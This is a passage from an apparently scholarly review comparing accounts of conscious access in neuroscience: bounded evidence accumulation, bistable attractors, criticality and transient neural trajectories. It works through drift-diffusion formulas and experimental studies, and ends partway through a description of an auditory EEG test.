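In the attractor models, a stimulus gains conscious access by pushing the cortex into a second stable state. A rival account explains the same yes-or-no reports without that state. In this account, the brain adds up noisy evidence over time, and a person becomes aware of something when the total reaches a bound. Reaching the bound commits the brain to reporting the stimulus or engaging with it in some other way. Until then, evidence can accumulate without the person knowing.

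### A decision to engage

The idea comes from research on simple decisions. In a common experiment, a monkey watches flickering dots, some of which move in the same direction, and looks left or right to indicate that direction. Neurons in visual area MT fire at a noisy but roughly constant rate that depends on the strength of the motion, while neurons in parietal area LIP gradually fire faster as evidence for one direction builds up. The LIP neurons reach about the same rate some 70 milliseconds before the eyes move, whether the decision was fast or slow. Shadlen and Kiani (2011), in *Consciousness as a Decision to Engage*, interpret this rate as a bound that ends deliberation. They had earlier found that monkeys also stop using evidence early when the experimenter controls how long the dots stay on, so the bound doesn't depend on having to respond at once.

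Shadlen and Kiani propose that conscious states arise from similar decisions, in which the brain decides whether to turn on other circuits, for example to wake up, inspect an object or prepare a report. A sleeping person's brain ignores a partner's snoring but responds to a fire alarm.

Shadlen and Kiani explain inattentional blindness in the same way. Viewers counting the throws in a ball game often fail to see a gorilla walk among the players. The visual cortex responds more strongly to the gorilla than to many faint objects that people see, so a strong visual response is not enough for awareness. In their account, a nonconscious process has decided to continue with the counting instead of exploring the gorilla. Dehaene and Changeux attributed such failures to a workspace already occupied by other content.

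Many decisions to engage remain nonconscious. Shadlen and Kiani suspect that the conscious ones involve a capacity to report something or fit it into a narrative. In the Zuckerman Institute interview *How Consciousness May Emerge from Non-Conscious Thoughts*, Shadlen argues that conscious thoughts begin as nonconscious ones and change into a form suited to communicating with others or oneself.

Shadlen and Kiani acknowledge that their proposal doesn't explain how reaching a bound in one circuit turns on another, why experience seems unified if the brain makes many separate decisions, or what an experience feels like. They also doubt that any brain structure could serve as a central workspace, although they think parts of the thalamus could plausibly switch cortical circuits on. They therefore disagree with workspace theory about the brain's architecture as well as its dynamics.

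### The probability of reaching a bound

The standard mathematical version is the drift-diffusion model. Let x be the accumulated evidence, which starts at zero and changes according to

dx = μ dt + σ dW.

The drift μ is the average evidence per unit of time, and a stronger stimulus has a higher drift. The term dW is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of dt, and σ sets its size. A person detects the stimulus if x reaches the bound B within time T.

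Detections include two groups of trials. In one, x is above B at time T, so it must have crossed the bound on the way. In the other, x reached B but then fell back below it. Without drift, noise is equally likely to carry x up or down after it reaches B, so both groups are equally common. With drift, the paths that end below B need a different weight, and the total probability is

P = Φ((μT − B)/(σ√T)) + exp(2μB/σ²) Φ((−μT − B)/(σ√T)).

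Here, Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. The first term covers the trials that end above the bound, and the second covers those that cross it but fall back below.

With B, T and σ all equal to 1, drifts of 0, 1 and 2 give detection probabilities of about 0.32, 0.67 and 0.92. The share of hits rises smoothly with stimulus strength, even though each trial is either a hit or a miss. One running total and a bound are enough to produce this pattern without a bistable network.

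The 0.32 at zero drift is a false-alarm rate, since noise alone reached the bound. Raising the bound to 2 lowers this rate to about 0.05, and a drift of 1.75 then produces hits on about half of trials. But if the observer has to wait four times as long, the false-alarm rate returns to 0.32 because the noise has more time to build up.

A leak reduces this problem. The equation becomes

dx = (μ − λx) dt + σ dW,

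where λ is the rate at which old evidence loses its influence. Without noise, x would settle at μ/λ. If that level is below the bound, the stimulus can be detected only with the help of noise, however long it lasts. Once the stimulus ends, x decays towards zero.

### Timing a decision with a clock

Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017), in *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, tested whether people notice when they reach a bound. Five participants judged whether dots were moving left or right. The motion strength C, the probability that a dot moved in the direction set for that trial instead of reappearing at random, ranged from 0 to 51.2 percent. The dots appeared for 200 to 800 milliseconds, and for the full 800 on three quarters of trials. After a further delay, participants indicated the direction, then set a clock hand to where it had been when they felt they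 had decided.

No outward event marks that moment, so Kang and colleagues needed an indirect check. They used the model's link between decision time and accuracy. With bounds at B and −B, a drift of κC and σ = 1, and leaving out a small correction for bias,

mean decision time = (B/κC) tanh(κCB)

probability of a correct choice = 1/(1 + exp(−2κCB)).

The clock settings also include a constant delay. Fitting the first equation to the settings gives B and κ, and the second equation then predicts the choices without further adjustment. For one participant, B was 0.62 and κ was 40.4. With these values, the equations predict an average decision time of 0.32 seconds and 83 percent correct choices at a motion strength of 3.2 percent, and 0.12 seconds and more than 99 percent correct choices at 12.8 percent.

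The clock settings predicted the choices of four participants well, and significantly better than shuffled settings did. The fifth participant's settings did not, although his reaction times in a later experiment fitted the model normally. Kang and colleagues also examined trials in which the estimated decision time was near the middle of an 800-millisecond display. On those trials, random fluctuations in the motion influenced the choice more in the first half of the display than in the second. The difference was smaller on trials with other estimated decision times (p < 0.007), which suggests the clock settings marked when participants stopped using the evidence.

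Participants set the clock earlier on trials with 200-millisecond displays, even though they were generally less accurate on those trials. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that they used the clock to express confidence, setting it earlier when they felt more certain.

The experiment is good evidence that people can notice reaching a decision. It is weaker evidence about how people become aware of a stimulus, because participants could see the dots throughout. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been conscious of the motion while they deliberated. Their broader proposal, that every conscious content results from an at least provisional decision to report it, is speculative.

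The clock is also a poor measure of the absolute time of awareness. The constant delay ranged from 131 to 790 milliseconds among the four successful participants. Recordings from monkeys suggest that motion takes about 200 milliseconds to start affecting the accumulated evidence. Unless accumulation starts sooner in people, the participant with the 131-millisecond delay must have set the clock too early.

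### Feeling a faint vibration

The experiments in *Evidence accumulation relates to perceptual consciousness and monitoring* (Pereira, Megevand and colleagues, 2021) are closer to those on ignition because participants either detected or missed a stimulus. In three of the 2021 experiments, a patient with epilepsy received 100-millisecond vibrations on the wrist while an array of tiny electrodes recorded from the posterior parietal cortex.

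| Task | Neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Press a key on feeling a vibration | 81 of 186 | Different firing on hits and misses |
| Wait at least a second, then report detection and confidence | 17 of 86 | A difference between hits and misses that depended on confidence |
| No task, with vibrations of varying strength | 14 of 96 | More firing for stronger vibrations |

In the first experiment, the patient detected 41 percent of the vibrations and took 0.71 seconds on average to respond. For 14 of the 81 neurons, the slope of the firing rate was related to response time, as one would expect if those neurons were accumulating evidence. Reports were delayed in the second experiment, so the difference between hits and misses is unlikely to have come only from preparing a movement.

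The fourth experiment recorded scalp activity from 18 healthy volunteers. Pereira and colleagues fitted a leaky accumulator to the data. After each simulated vibration, the drift rose briefly, and the trial was a hit if the evidence reached a bound within a three-second window. Confidence depended on how far the evidence was from the bound at its highest point. Confidence in a "no" response could therefore vary, even though the evidence never reached the bound. The model reproduced the distributions of confidence well for hits, misses and correct "no" responses (average correlations of 0.80 to 0.83), but poorly for false alarms (0.33).

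This measure of confidence works only if accumulation continues past the bound, because otherwise every hit would have the same highest total. The patient's neurons did keep increasing their firing shortly after the key press, whereas the firing of LIP neurons in monkeys drops sharply after a decision. Pereira and colleagues suggest that crossing the bound might trigger ignition across the brain, but they recorded from too few areas to test this.

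Two of the results are less informative than they may seem. For the scalp signal in the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the weighted combination of electrodes that best separated hits from misses, so the separation itself is weak evidence for the model. In the experiment without a task, nobody asked the patient which vibrations they felt. More firing for stronger vibrations is compatible with accumulation, but an ordinary sensory neuron would also fire more.

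Stockart, Msheik and colleagues (2025) extended this work to vision in *Cortical evidence accumulation for visual perception occurs irrespective of reports*. In three preregistered experiments with a total of 29 participants, they used electrodes inside the brain to measure high-gamma activity, a fast electrical signal that roughly follows the firing of nearby neurons. When participants responded immediately, the slope of this signal in visual, inferior frontal and anterior insular cortex correlated with their reaction times.

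Stockart and colleagues also found that the signal in the ventral visual cortex distinguished seen from unseen stimuli when participants reported later, and strong from weak stimuli when they only watched. The signal is therefore unlikely to depend on making a report. The finding also suggests that some of the relevant accumulation takes place in visual cortex, outside the frontal and parietal areas emphasized in workspace theory. But a response to stimulus strength during passive viewing doesn't show which stimuli a person consciously saw.

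### Dehaene's combination of accumulation and ignition

Accumulating evidence cannot be enough for conscious access, because the brain also accumulates it from stimuli that people don't notice. *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* (Dehaene, 2009) reviews an experiment by Vorberg and colleagues in which participants responded to the direction of an arrow. A masked arrow shown beforehand sped up their responses if it pointed the same way and slowed them if it pointed the other way. The effect grew with the interval between the arrows, as if participants accumulated evidence from the first arrow until the second one appeared. In other experiments, masked cues influenced which of two tasks people prepared to do.

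Reaching a bound in a motor circuit may not be enough for ignition. Dehaene notes that unseen stimuli occasionally cause an actual response, which participants usually regard as an unintended error. The bound account therefore has to specify which accumulator must reach its bound. Shadlen and Kiani propose one that leads to a possible report.

In Dehaene's account, specialized circuits accumulate evidence locally without awareness, and a stimulus becomes conscious only if enough of their activity reaches the workspace to ignite it. The bound is therefore a tipping point in the network's activity. Ignition also preserves the information, whereas the influence of an unseen stimulus usually disappears after about half a second.

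de Lange, van Gaal and colleagues (2011), in *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making*, found a pattern that fits this combination. Evidence already accumulated when visibility was low, but it reached a higher level when visibility was high. Only highly visible information led participants to adjust their processing strategically to what they expected. These results support a role for visibility in flexible decisions, but a higher level of accumulated evidence could occur with or without a second stable state.

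### A bistable circuit as an approximate integrator

The two accounts are hard to separate partly because a small change in one parameter can turn an accumulator into a circuit that tips towards one of two outcomes. *The time course of perceptual choice* (2001) presents a model with leaky accumulators that compete, and special cases of it match ordinary drift-diffusion. A simplified version with two accumulators shows why. Let each have a leak λ and inhibit the other with strength β:

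dx₁ = (μ₁ − λx₁ − βx₂) dt + noise

dx₂ = (μ₂ − λx₂ − βx₁) dt + noise.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the difference D between the two totals:

dD = (μ₁ − μ₂ − (λ − β)D) dt + noise.

If β is smaller than λ, D leaks away. If they are equal, the leak cancels and D follows the drift-diffusion equation exactly. If β is larger, D = 0 becomes an unstable balance point, and any lead one accumulator gains tends to grow. In a real circuit, firing rates cannot grow forever, so D eventually settles at one of two attractors.

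A small disturbance near the unstable state of a circuit with time constant τ and loop gain a grows by a factor of about 2.7 every τ/(a − 1). This takes only 13 milliseconds in the single unit from the first section, so the unit has little time to combine evidence before it settles into a state. With the 100-millisecond time constant of NMDA receptors and a loop gain of 1.2, the same growth takes 500 milliseconds. The effect of an early piece of evidence would grow by only about 50 percent over 200 milliseconds, so the circuit would weight early and late evidence almost equally. Wong and Wang's decision network does this near its balance point. Farther away, its activity changes faster and settles into an attractor, which ends the decision much as a bound would.

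Evidence from timing fits either a bound or an attractor model. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, motion had less influence after the estimated time of the decision. A bound would explain this because deliberation ends once the evidence reaches it. But late evidence would also have little effect on a circuit that has already moved far towards one attractor.

Sorting trials by the participant's report can also make it look as if there are separate high and low states when the model has neither. In the drift-diffusion example with μ, B, T and σ all equal to 1, suppose x continues to change after it reaches the bound. The final totals across all trials then form a single bell curve centered on 1, but the average total is about 1.5 for hits and close to 0 for misses. Distributions of activity on single trials are more informative than these averages.

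The same scalp signal can also support either account. In *The EEG signature of sensory evidence accumulation during decision formation*, Tagliabue, Veniero and colleagues (2019) found that the centro-parietal positivity, a late wave that researchers associate with accumulating evidence, closely tracked what participants said they experienced. Dehaene and Changeux favored a similar late positive wave, the P3b, as a marker of ignition.

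### Where the jump occurs and what sustains the percept

In an attractor model, the discontinuity is in the activity itself, which diverges on either side of the unstable state. In the model by Pereira and colleagues, crossing the bound does not change the accumulated evidence. Totals just above and just below it are nearly equal, and the discontinuity arises only when another process treats one as "yes" and the other as "no".

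A bound is easy to write into an equation, but in the brain some mechanism has to turn a graded firing rate into a commitment. Shadlen and Kiani admit they can't explain this step. A small bistable circuit could do it, and so could a circuit with one stable state and a very steep response. Evidence that perception relies on a graded accumulator therefore wouldn't settle whether a switch exists elsewhere. It would be stronger evidence against the idea that the global activity itself is the switch.

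Where the jump occurs also matters in practice. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one project on leaky accumulation seeks markers of conscious experience that don't depend only on verbal reports, partly for patients who cannot communicate. If awareness begins at a certain level of a graded signal, researchers need a way to find that level in a patient who cannot say when it has been reached. A jump in the activity would be easier to recognize, if they already knew that it marked conscious access.

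The accounts also differ on what happens after the evidence reaches the bound. The basic drift-diffusion model describes how a decision ends but has no mechanism for sustaining a percept. In the example with a drift of 1, about 17 percent of all trials reach the bound and then end below it. If these trials count as hits, something must have recorded the crossing.

*Leaky evidence accumulation accounts for perceptual confidence and subjective duration*, a 2025 preprint, instead proposes that a percept begins when the evidence rises above a perceptual threshold and ends when the leak brings it back down. This threshold can be lower than the one for reporting the percept, so the model separates experience from the commitment to report, two things Kang and colleagues had linked closely. It also allows for experiences that fall short of conscious access in the narrow sense, when the evidence has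 passed the perceptual threshold but is not yet sufficient for a report.

On this account, stronger evidence should produce a longer percept. If the input stops when the evidence is at its peak, and noise is negligible, the percept lasts for another ln(peak/threshold)/λ seconds, where λ is the leak rate. With a leak of 2 per second, that is 0.35 seconds if the peak is twice the threshold and 0.69 seconds if it is four times as high. But in Dehaene and Changeux's 2005 network, ignition lasted about the same time after any brief stimulus that triggered it, as long as vigilance stayed the same.

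A leaky total of evidence is less suited to keeping a content available for several seconds of reasoning, because it soon falls below the threshold unless new evidence keeps arriving. A slower leak would keep the total above the threshold for longer, but it would also let more noise build up before the stimulus. The account therefore needs a separate memory for contents that outlast their evidence, and that memory could itself be an attractor.

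## The view that ignition is critical, metastable or transient activity

Attractor models and Dehaene's combination of accumulation and ignition both rely on a high-activity state that lasts for a while. Three other proposals explain sudden, widespread activity without two discrete stable states. According to the criticality account, the cortex operates so close to the point where activity becomes self-sustaining that a small input can have very large effects. In metastable dynamics, activity lingers near a state that is not fully stable, then moves on. In the transient-trajectory account, a perceived stimulus sends activity along a reproducible path, and the brain never needs to settle anywhere on it. Writers often combine these ideas, but a network can be metastable without being critical, and it can follow a reproducible path without lingering near any state.

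### Cascades near a critical point

A branching process is the simplest model of criticality. Suppose each active unit triggers m others on average. One active unit then leads to m units in the next generation, m² in the one after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the average total, including the first unit, is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

The same formula applies to the feedback loops in models of the measured wiring, so the total again rises from 10 at m = 0.9 to 100 at m = 0.99 and has no limit at the critical point, m = 1.

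Individual cascades differ widely from the average. Suppose the number of units that each active unit triggers follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37 percent of cascades then end with the first unit, 8 percent reach at least 100 activations, and 0.8 percent reach at least 10,000. Identical inputs therefore have effects of every size, whereas in a bistable network near its threshold, the responses to identical inputs fall into two clusters.

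Above m = 1, cascades again have two kinds of outcome. Some die out early, and the others grow until they run out of units to activate. Chance determines which happens while only a few units are active, even though the result looks all-or-none. With m = 1.1, about 18 percent of cascades that start from a single unit survive, compared with 98 percent of those that start from 20. A bistable network, by contrast, returns to its low state after any disturbance that stays within that state's basin.

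### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

Cascades in a real network cannot grow forever, because some signals reach units that are already active. If r is the fraction of active units, a simple equation that allows for this is

τ dr/dt = −r + mr(1 − r).

Below m = 1, activity dies out. Above it, activity settles at r = 1 − 1/m, which is 0.01 at m = 1.01, 0.09 at m = 1.1 and 0.5 at m = 2. The transition is continuous because the active state grows smoothly from zero. No value of m gives two stable states, so this network has no hysteresis. In the bistable unit with w = 1, the rate instead jumps from 0.11 to almost 1. Dehaene and Changeux meant this discontinuous type when they called ignition a first-order transition.

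Both types occur in the single self-exciting unit, which becomes bistable when w exceeds 0.4. The unit is critical when w is exactly 0.4 and the input is 0.3. It still has only one stable state for each input, but raising the input by 0.001 raises its rate from 0.50 to 0.62. Without recurrence, the same change would raise the rate by at most 0.0025. In this unit, the critical point separates a steep response from bistability, so a small change in recurrent strength can turn one into the other.

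Small disturbances die out slowly near a continuous transition, an effect physicists call critical slowing. In the equation above, with τ = 20 milliseconds and m = 0.99, recovery has a time constant of 2 seconds. But the bistable unit also recovers slowly near the input at which its low state disappears. Slow recovery is therefore evidence that a network is close to a transition, but it does not show whether that transition is continuous.

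### Tagliazucchi's critical network

Tagliazucchi (2017), in *The signatures of conscious access and phenomenology*, applied criticality to conscious access. His model has 998 nodes, each representing about 1.5 square centimeters of human cortex, with connection strengths from scans of five men. Each node is inactive, active or refractory, meaning temporarily unable to respond. At every time step, all nodes follow three rules:

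- An inactive node becomes active if its connections from active nodes have a combined strength above a threshold T.
- An active node becomes refractory.
- A refractory node becomes inactive again with a probability of 0.1.

Except in the simulations of competing stimuli, each run starts with one active node, and nodes never become active spontaneously. T represents both the strength of the stimulus and the properties of the cortex that affect how activity spreads. Under the first rule, a lower T makes it easier for activity to spread, although some passages in the article describe the reverse.

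Activity spreads outward from the first node and dies out when spreading is difficult, but continues indefinitely when spreading is easy. For starting points in the primary visual and auditory areas, the probability of sustained activity changed most steeply at about T = 0.045, which Tagliazucchi took as the critical threshold. He identified conscious access with activity that sustains itself at this threshold.

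Tagliazucchi then calculated several quantities that other researchers had linked to consciousness. Mutual information, which measures how much one node's activity reveals about another's, peaked at the critical threshold for almost all starting points, among both nearby and distant nodes. Integrated information, or Φ, also peaked at approximately the critical threshold. Φ measures how much better the past of a whole network predicts its present than the pasts of two separate parts do, and integrated information theory treats a high Φ as a sign of consciousness. Calculating Φ exactly for 998 nodes was impractical, so he used the average activity of six groups of nodes. A measure of how hard the activity was to compress peaked at a slightly higher threshold, and the variability of the coupling between groups peaked at a slightly lower one.

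Tagliazucchi concluded that workspace theory and integrated information theory could be compatible, with the first explaining access and the second experience. The peaks are weaker evidence about ignition. One would expect richer patterns at intermediate levels of activity, because nodes share little information when activity dies out and all behave alike when it saturates the network. The measures also describe continuing activity rather than the few hundred milliseconds after a stimulus.

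Whichever sensory area the activity started in, the nodes that shared the most information were in the precuneus and the angular gyri, towards the back of the brain. The core that Castro and colleagues identified was also mostly at the back. Tagliazucchi cautioned that the wiring and the choice of starting points probably influenced his result.

Tagliazucchi also simulated competition by letting nodes that were active or refractory for one stimulus block the other. A second activation of the same area rarely survived if it came soon after the first. He compared this to backward masking, but it is closer to the attentional blink. In backward masking, the second stimulus hides the first, as in the experiment by Del Cul and colleagues. Simultaneous activations in the left and right visual cortex never both became self-sustaining, which he compared to binocular rivalry. The comparison is loose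 because each eye sends signals to both hemispheres, and the simulation produced exclusion without the alternation that people experience.

Tagliazucchi did not test whether sustained activity in the model grows smoothly from zero or appears with a jump, so whether the transition is continuous remains open. Nodes may need several active neighbors to exceed their threshold, which can make a transition discontinuous. With a low enough threshold, the network can also stay silent forever or remain active, depending on whether something has activated a node. This resembles the history dependence of an attractor model.

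The model does not explain why the brain would stay at the critical point, though Tagliazucchi suggested that plasticity might keep it there. He cites recordings of neural cascades of widely varying sizes, and studies in which signs of criticality weakened during anesthesia and deep sleep. These findings concern the brain's overall state, so they could be correct even if each perceived stimulus switched a bistable network from one state to the other.

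### Perception that makes itself unstable

Friston, Breakspear and Deco (2012), in *Perception and self-organized instability*, argue that perception pushes the brain towards instability. In their theory, the brain estimates what caused its sensory input and adjusts the estimate to reduce free energy, an upper bound on how surprising the input is. The estimate settles like a ball rolling into a valley. If the valley has curvature γ in some direction, a small disturbance in that direction fades roughly as exp(−γt).

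Free energy includes a term ½ ln γ for each direction, whose derivative with respect to γ is 1/(2γ). Other things being equal, flattening the valley therefore lowers free energy, most strongly in directions that are already nearly flat. The brain should end up with estimates that new evidence can easily dislodge. An estimate in a steep valley would be more precise but harder to revise.

Friston and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated bird that hears silence followed by an irregular song. The bird can interpret the sound as silence, a fairly regular song or an irregular one. To measure critical slowing, they calculated the share of a disturbance in each direction that would remain after 128 milliseconds (eight time steps), then added up the shares. A direction with a decay rate of 0.5 per step contributes 0.02, and one with a rate of 0.05 contributes 0.67. Slowing increased after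 the song began, and the bird's estimate switched to the correct category during the same period.

They repeated the simulation with 64 levels of confidence in the bird's expectations about how the song unfolds. When confidence was too high, the bird went on predicting silence, and when it was too low, the bird gave its prediction errors too little weight to change the category. At intermediate levels, the average probability assigned to the correct category reached about 70 percent, and slowing was pronounced only at these levels.

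Friston and colleagues describe the switch as perceptual ignition, but they present the simulation only as a proof of principle. They built three categories and a winner-takes-all rule into the model, so slowing alone cannot explain why the switch was nearly categorical. The song also continued after the switch, so the simulation does not show whether the new state would outlast its input.

### Chains of saddles

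Activity can also linger near a saddle, a fixed point that attracts the network in most directions and repels it in at least one. The network approaches along an attracting direction, slows near the saddle, and leaves along a repelling one. If that path leads to another saddle, the network passes through a sequence of temporary states, none of which is an attractor. Mikhail Rabinovich and colleagues developed this idea in *Transient Cognitive Dynamics, Metastability, and Decision Making* (2008), where they call the region around a chain of saddles a stable heteroclinic channel.

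The channel is reliable if each saddle pulls activity in faster than it pushes it out. *Robust sequential working memory recall in heterogeneous cognitive networks* (2014) expresses this condition as a saddle value ν, the slowest rate of attraction divided by the rate of repulsion, which must exceed 1. Suppose the network enters a saddle's neighborhood with a displacement of 0.01 along the repelling direction and leaves when this displacement reaches 1. Over that time, a deviation of 1 in the slowest attracting direction shrinks to 0.01 to the power ν. The remaining deviation is 0.0001 if ν = 2, but 0.1 if ν = 0.5, which is ten times the displacement the network arrived with.

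The visit lasts ln(1/0.01) divided by the repulsion rate, or 230 milliseconds for a rate of 20 per second. A displacement ten times smaller would add 115 milliseconds. Noise therefore affects how long each state lasts. Without noise, a network on a repeating chain can take longer and longer to leave each saddle.

Some of the evidence comes from the insect antennal lobe, which processes smells. According to *Heteroclinic networks for brain dynamics*, a 2023 review, the lobe turns a constant odor into a changing sequence of activity, and similar odors produce similar sequences. *Chunking dynamics* (2014) states that such sequences must withstand noise and depend on the input that caused them. Neither requirement gives a detection threshold, so to explain ignition, a saddle model also needs a boundary between the starting states that lead into the channel and those that do not.

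### The path of a perceived stimulus

Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017), in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, looked for such paths in people. Eleven participants saw a faint striped patch for 33 to 67 milliseconds, and several seconds later reported its tilt and whether they had seen it. They reported seeing it on 48.9 percent of trials. When they had not seen it, they still guessed the tilt correctly 62 percent of the time.

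Baria and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to measure the magnetic fields of participants' brains with 273 sensors. The readings at any moment define a point in a 273-dimensional space, and successive points form a trajectory. Five combinations of sensors captured about 72 percent of the variation in slow activity (below 5 Hz).

On seen trials, the slow activity changed much faster after the stimulus. Its speed peaked at about 400 milliseconds and returned to baseline after about a second. Meanwhile, the activity became more reproducible, as the trajectories of different seen trials moved closer together. The volume they occupied in the five-dimensional space fell by 48 percent, compared with 18 percent for trials on which participants missed the patch but guessed correctly.

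The trajectories also differed before the stimulus. Up to 1.8 seconds in advance, a classifier could use the slow activity to predict better than chance whether participants would report seeing the patch. Its accuracy peaked at 80 percent after the stimulus. The early effect was less consistent across people. Over the last second before the stimulus, prediction was significantly above chance in 5 of the 11 participants. The early effect might also partly reflect a readiness to answer "seen", which was hard to measure because each participant had only 6 to 10 trials without a patch.

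Schurger, Sarigiannidis and colleagues (2015), in *Cortical activity is more stable when sensory stimuli are consciously perceived*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They also used stimuli near the threshold of visibility and found that seen trials varied less from one another. But within each seen trial, the activity pattern was more stable over time, and this stability alone could classify trials as seen or unseen. In patients with disorders of consciousness who heard sounds, the same measure varied with their diagnosed level of consciousness. Differences in signal strength did not explain the results.

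Both studies found that activity was more reproducible on seen trials, and they disagreed only about its stability. *Robust, Transient Neural Dynamics during Conscious Perception* (He, 2018) distinguishes reproducibility from stability. Activity can change quickly but follow the same sequence on every trial, or it can stay constant within each trial but settle on a different pattern each time.

The results also depend on which frequencies researchers examine. The table shows what Baria and colleagues found within single trials.

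| Frequency | Speed of change on seen trials | Could the pattern reveal whether the patch was seen? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 Hz | higher than on unseen trials | yes |
| 5 to 30 Hz | lower than on unseen trials | no better than chance |
| Above 30 Hz | no significant difference | no better than chance |

Schurger and colleagues analyzed a broad range of frequencies, in which faster activity has more influence on measures of change over time. According to He, slow activity matters more for perception because it distinguishes seen from unseen trials best. However, the classifiers that failed at higher frequencies used the pattern at one moment, whereas Schurger and colleagues classified trials by how steady the pattern was. The stability of fast activity could therefore still carry information about perception.

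The slow activity in Baria and colleagues' study fits poorly with the long, steady plateau in Klatzmann and colleagues' model of the macaque cortex. For about a second, starting 200 milliseconds after the patch, the pattern of activity kept changing, so classifiers trained at one moment worked well only near that moment. The pattern then became stable until the end of the trial, perhaps because participants were remembering their judgment.

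A network also changes quickly while it moves into an attractor, so high speed does not rule attractors out. Activity below 5 Hz cannot show changes much faster than a tenth of a second, so an ignited state that lasted 230 milliseconds, as in Dehaene and Changeux's 2005 network, would look more like a rise and fall than a plateau. Baria and colleagues themselves suggest that the seen and unseen trajectories might each have an "energy basin". The starting state would then determine the outcome, much as it does in a bistable network.

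He also argues that researchers should not expect perception to have one exact latency, because activity may reach the relevant region sooner or later depending on where it starts. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings inside the human brain, places the relevant responses in the prefrontal cortex and the visual cortex beyond V1. They begin about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, though this may vary between tasks and trials. The review adds that early prefrontal responses may partly reflect preparation to report. Such preparation could also affect the MEG results, because participants in Baria and colleagues' experiment reported on every trial.

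### Intrinsic ignition in resting activity

Gustavo Deco and Morten Kringelbach use "ignition" differently, to mean the spread of activity that follows a spontaneous rise in one brain region. *Novel Intrinsic Ignition Method Measuring Local-Global Integration Characterizes Wakefulness and Deep Sleep* (Deco, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2017) calls this intrinsic ignition and contrasts it with the extrinsic ignition that a stimulus causes.

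One study divided brain scans from 18 people into 90 regions. An event occurs when a region's signal rises above a fixed threshold. The study measured how many regions formed a connected group with similar timing over the next four images in the scan, about 8 seconds. A region's intrinsic ignition is the average size of this group after that region's events. Intrinsic ignition was higher in wakefulness than in deep sleep in all 90 regions.

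This method cannot detect the ignition that workspace theory describes. The signals it analyzes take 14 to 25 seconds to complete one cycle, while the late response to a seen stimulus begins within a few hundred milliseconds. Any sufficiently large rise in a region's signal counts as an event, so the method does not test whether activity is all-or-none. Participants also did not report what they perceived. The spontaneous ignition in Dehaene and Changeux's 2005 network differs too, because an assembly in that network jumped to a much higher level of firing.

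Deco and colleagues would expect a clear step in the ranking of regions by intrinsic ignition if the workspace were a distinct group of areas. They found a graded ranking with no clear boundary, but they consider this compatible with workspace theory because some regions still had more influence than others.

They also fitted a model in which each region is on the border between noise and regular oscillation. The coupling strength that best fitted the wakefulness data also produced the greatest differences in intrinsic ignition between regions. Weaker coupling best fitted the deep sleep data, which they suggest could mean that the sleeping brain is below the critical point. They left a direct test of this to future work.

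### Attractors that do not last

Attractor theorists can reply that an attractor need not hold activity forever. Friston and colleagues distinguish three ways activity can keep moving between states. A network can drift between attractors too weak to hold it, follow a chain of saddles, or be pushed by noise between ordinary attractors with shallow basins. They place many attractor models of perceptual decisions, including models of binocular rivalry, in the last group. Any of the three could produce a recording in which activity lingers and then moves on.

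In a simple model of noisy switching, the average stay in an attractor is proportional to exp(2ΔV/σ²), where ΔV is the height of the barrier around its basin and σ is the size of the noise. If a modest increase in noise lowers 2ΔV/σ² from 6 to 3, the average stay becomes about 20 times shorter, which can make a durable state look transient.

Adaptation has a similar effect without noise. At high vigilance, the unbroken series of ignitions in the 2005 network would have looked much like activity moving from one saddle to another. But when adaptation was removed, the network's ignited state persisted, whereas activity at a saddle would still eventually leave because the saddle itself repels it.

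Some workspace researchers also use the language of metastability. King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016) discuss the view that recurrent activity and "metastable representations" are critical to conscious perception. Schurger, Dehaene and colleagues describe a "transient stabilization" of cortical networks and compare it to a decision by the whole brain.

This reply makes attractor models more realistic but harder to refute, because a modeler with enough freedom to choose the noise and adaptation can make an attractor last almost any length of time. A brief percept, or activity that moves on after it, is therefore only weak evidence for or against a second stable state.

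## Measurements that could tell the accounts apart

Attractors, accumulators, and critical or transient dynamics can all make average activity rise steeply near the threshold of perception. Their predictions differ more for single trials and for what happens after the stimulus ends. The table gives the predictions of the simplest version of each account.

| Measurement | Bistable attractor | Accumulator with a bound | Critical or transient activity |
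|---|---|---|---|
| Single-trial activity near threshold | Two clusters | One cluster, except in circuits that register the decision | Critical: responses of every size. Transient: similar paths on seen trials |
| Variance across trials | Peaks near threshold | No peak | Critical: peaks near the critical point. Transient: falls on seen trials |
| Persistence after the stimulus | Same for weak and strong stimuli that ignite | Longer for stronger evidence | Critical: slow decay of variable length. Transient: a typical time course |
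| Hysteresis | Yes, even if input changes slowly | Only a lag, which vanishes if input changes slowly | Same as for an accumulator |
| Late disturbance | Dies out if small, ends the state if large | Shifts the total in proportion to its size, and matters little after the bound | Critical: can spread and fades slowly. Transient: fades as paths converge |

A peak in variance near threshold is evidence against a simple accumulator. In the drift-diffusion example with B, T and σ all equal to 1, the final total has a variance of 1 at every stimulus strength if accumulation continues past the bound. If accumulation stops at the bound, the variance falls as the stimulus gets stronger.

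But a steep response with one stable state also produces a peak. Suppose the input to the self-exciting unit with w = 0.3 varies between trials with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the mean input is 0.35, inputs within one standard deviation of the mean produce firing rates from 0.20 to 0.80. The corresponding range is only 0.02 to 0.06 for a mean of 0.15, and 0.94 to 0.98 for a mean of 0.55.

### Two outcomes for the same faint sound

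Sergent and colleagues directly tested for two clusters. Twenty people heard 200-millisecond vowels in continuous noise, at five levels from −13 to −5 decibels relative to the noise. Other trials had only noise. In an active session, participants identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In a passive session on another day, they heard the same sounds but did only unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic.

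Scalp electrodes recorded 64 signals at each moment. To reduce these to one number per trial, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the loudest vowels from noise alone, then measured how far each trial lay from the classifier's boundary. They fitted three models to these numbers:

- In the null model, activity follows the same bell curve whether or not there is a sound.
- In the unimodal model, activity follows a single bell curve whose mean rises along an S-shaped curve as the sound gets louder.
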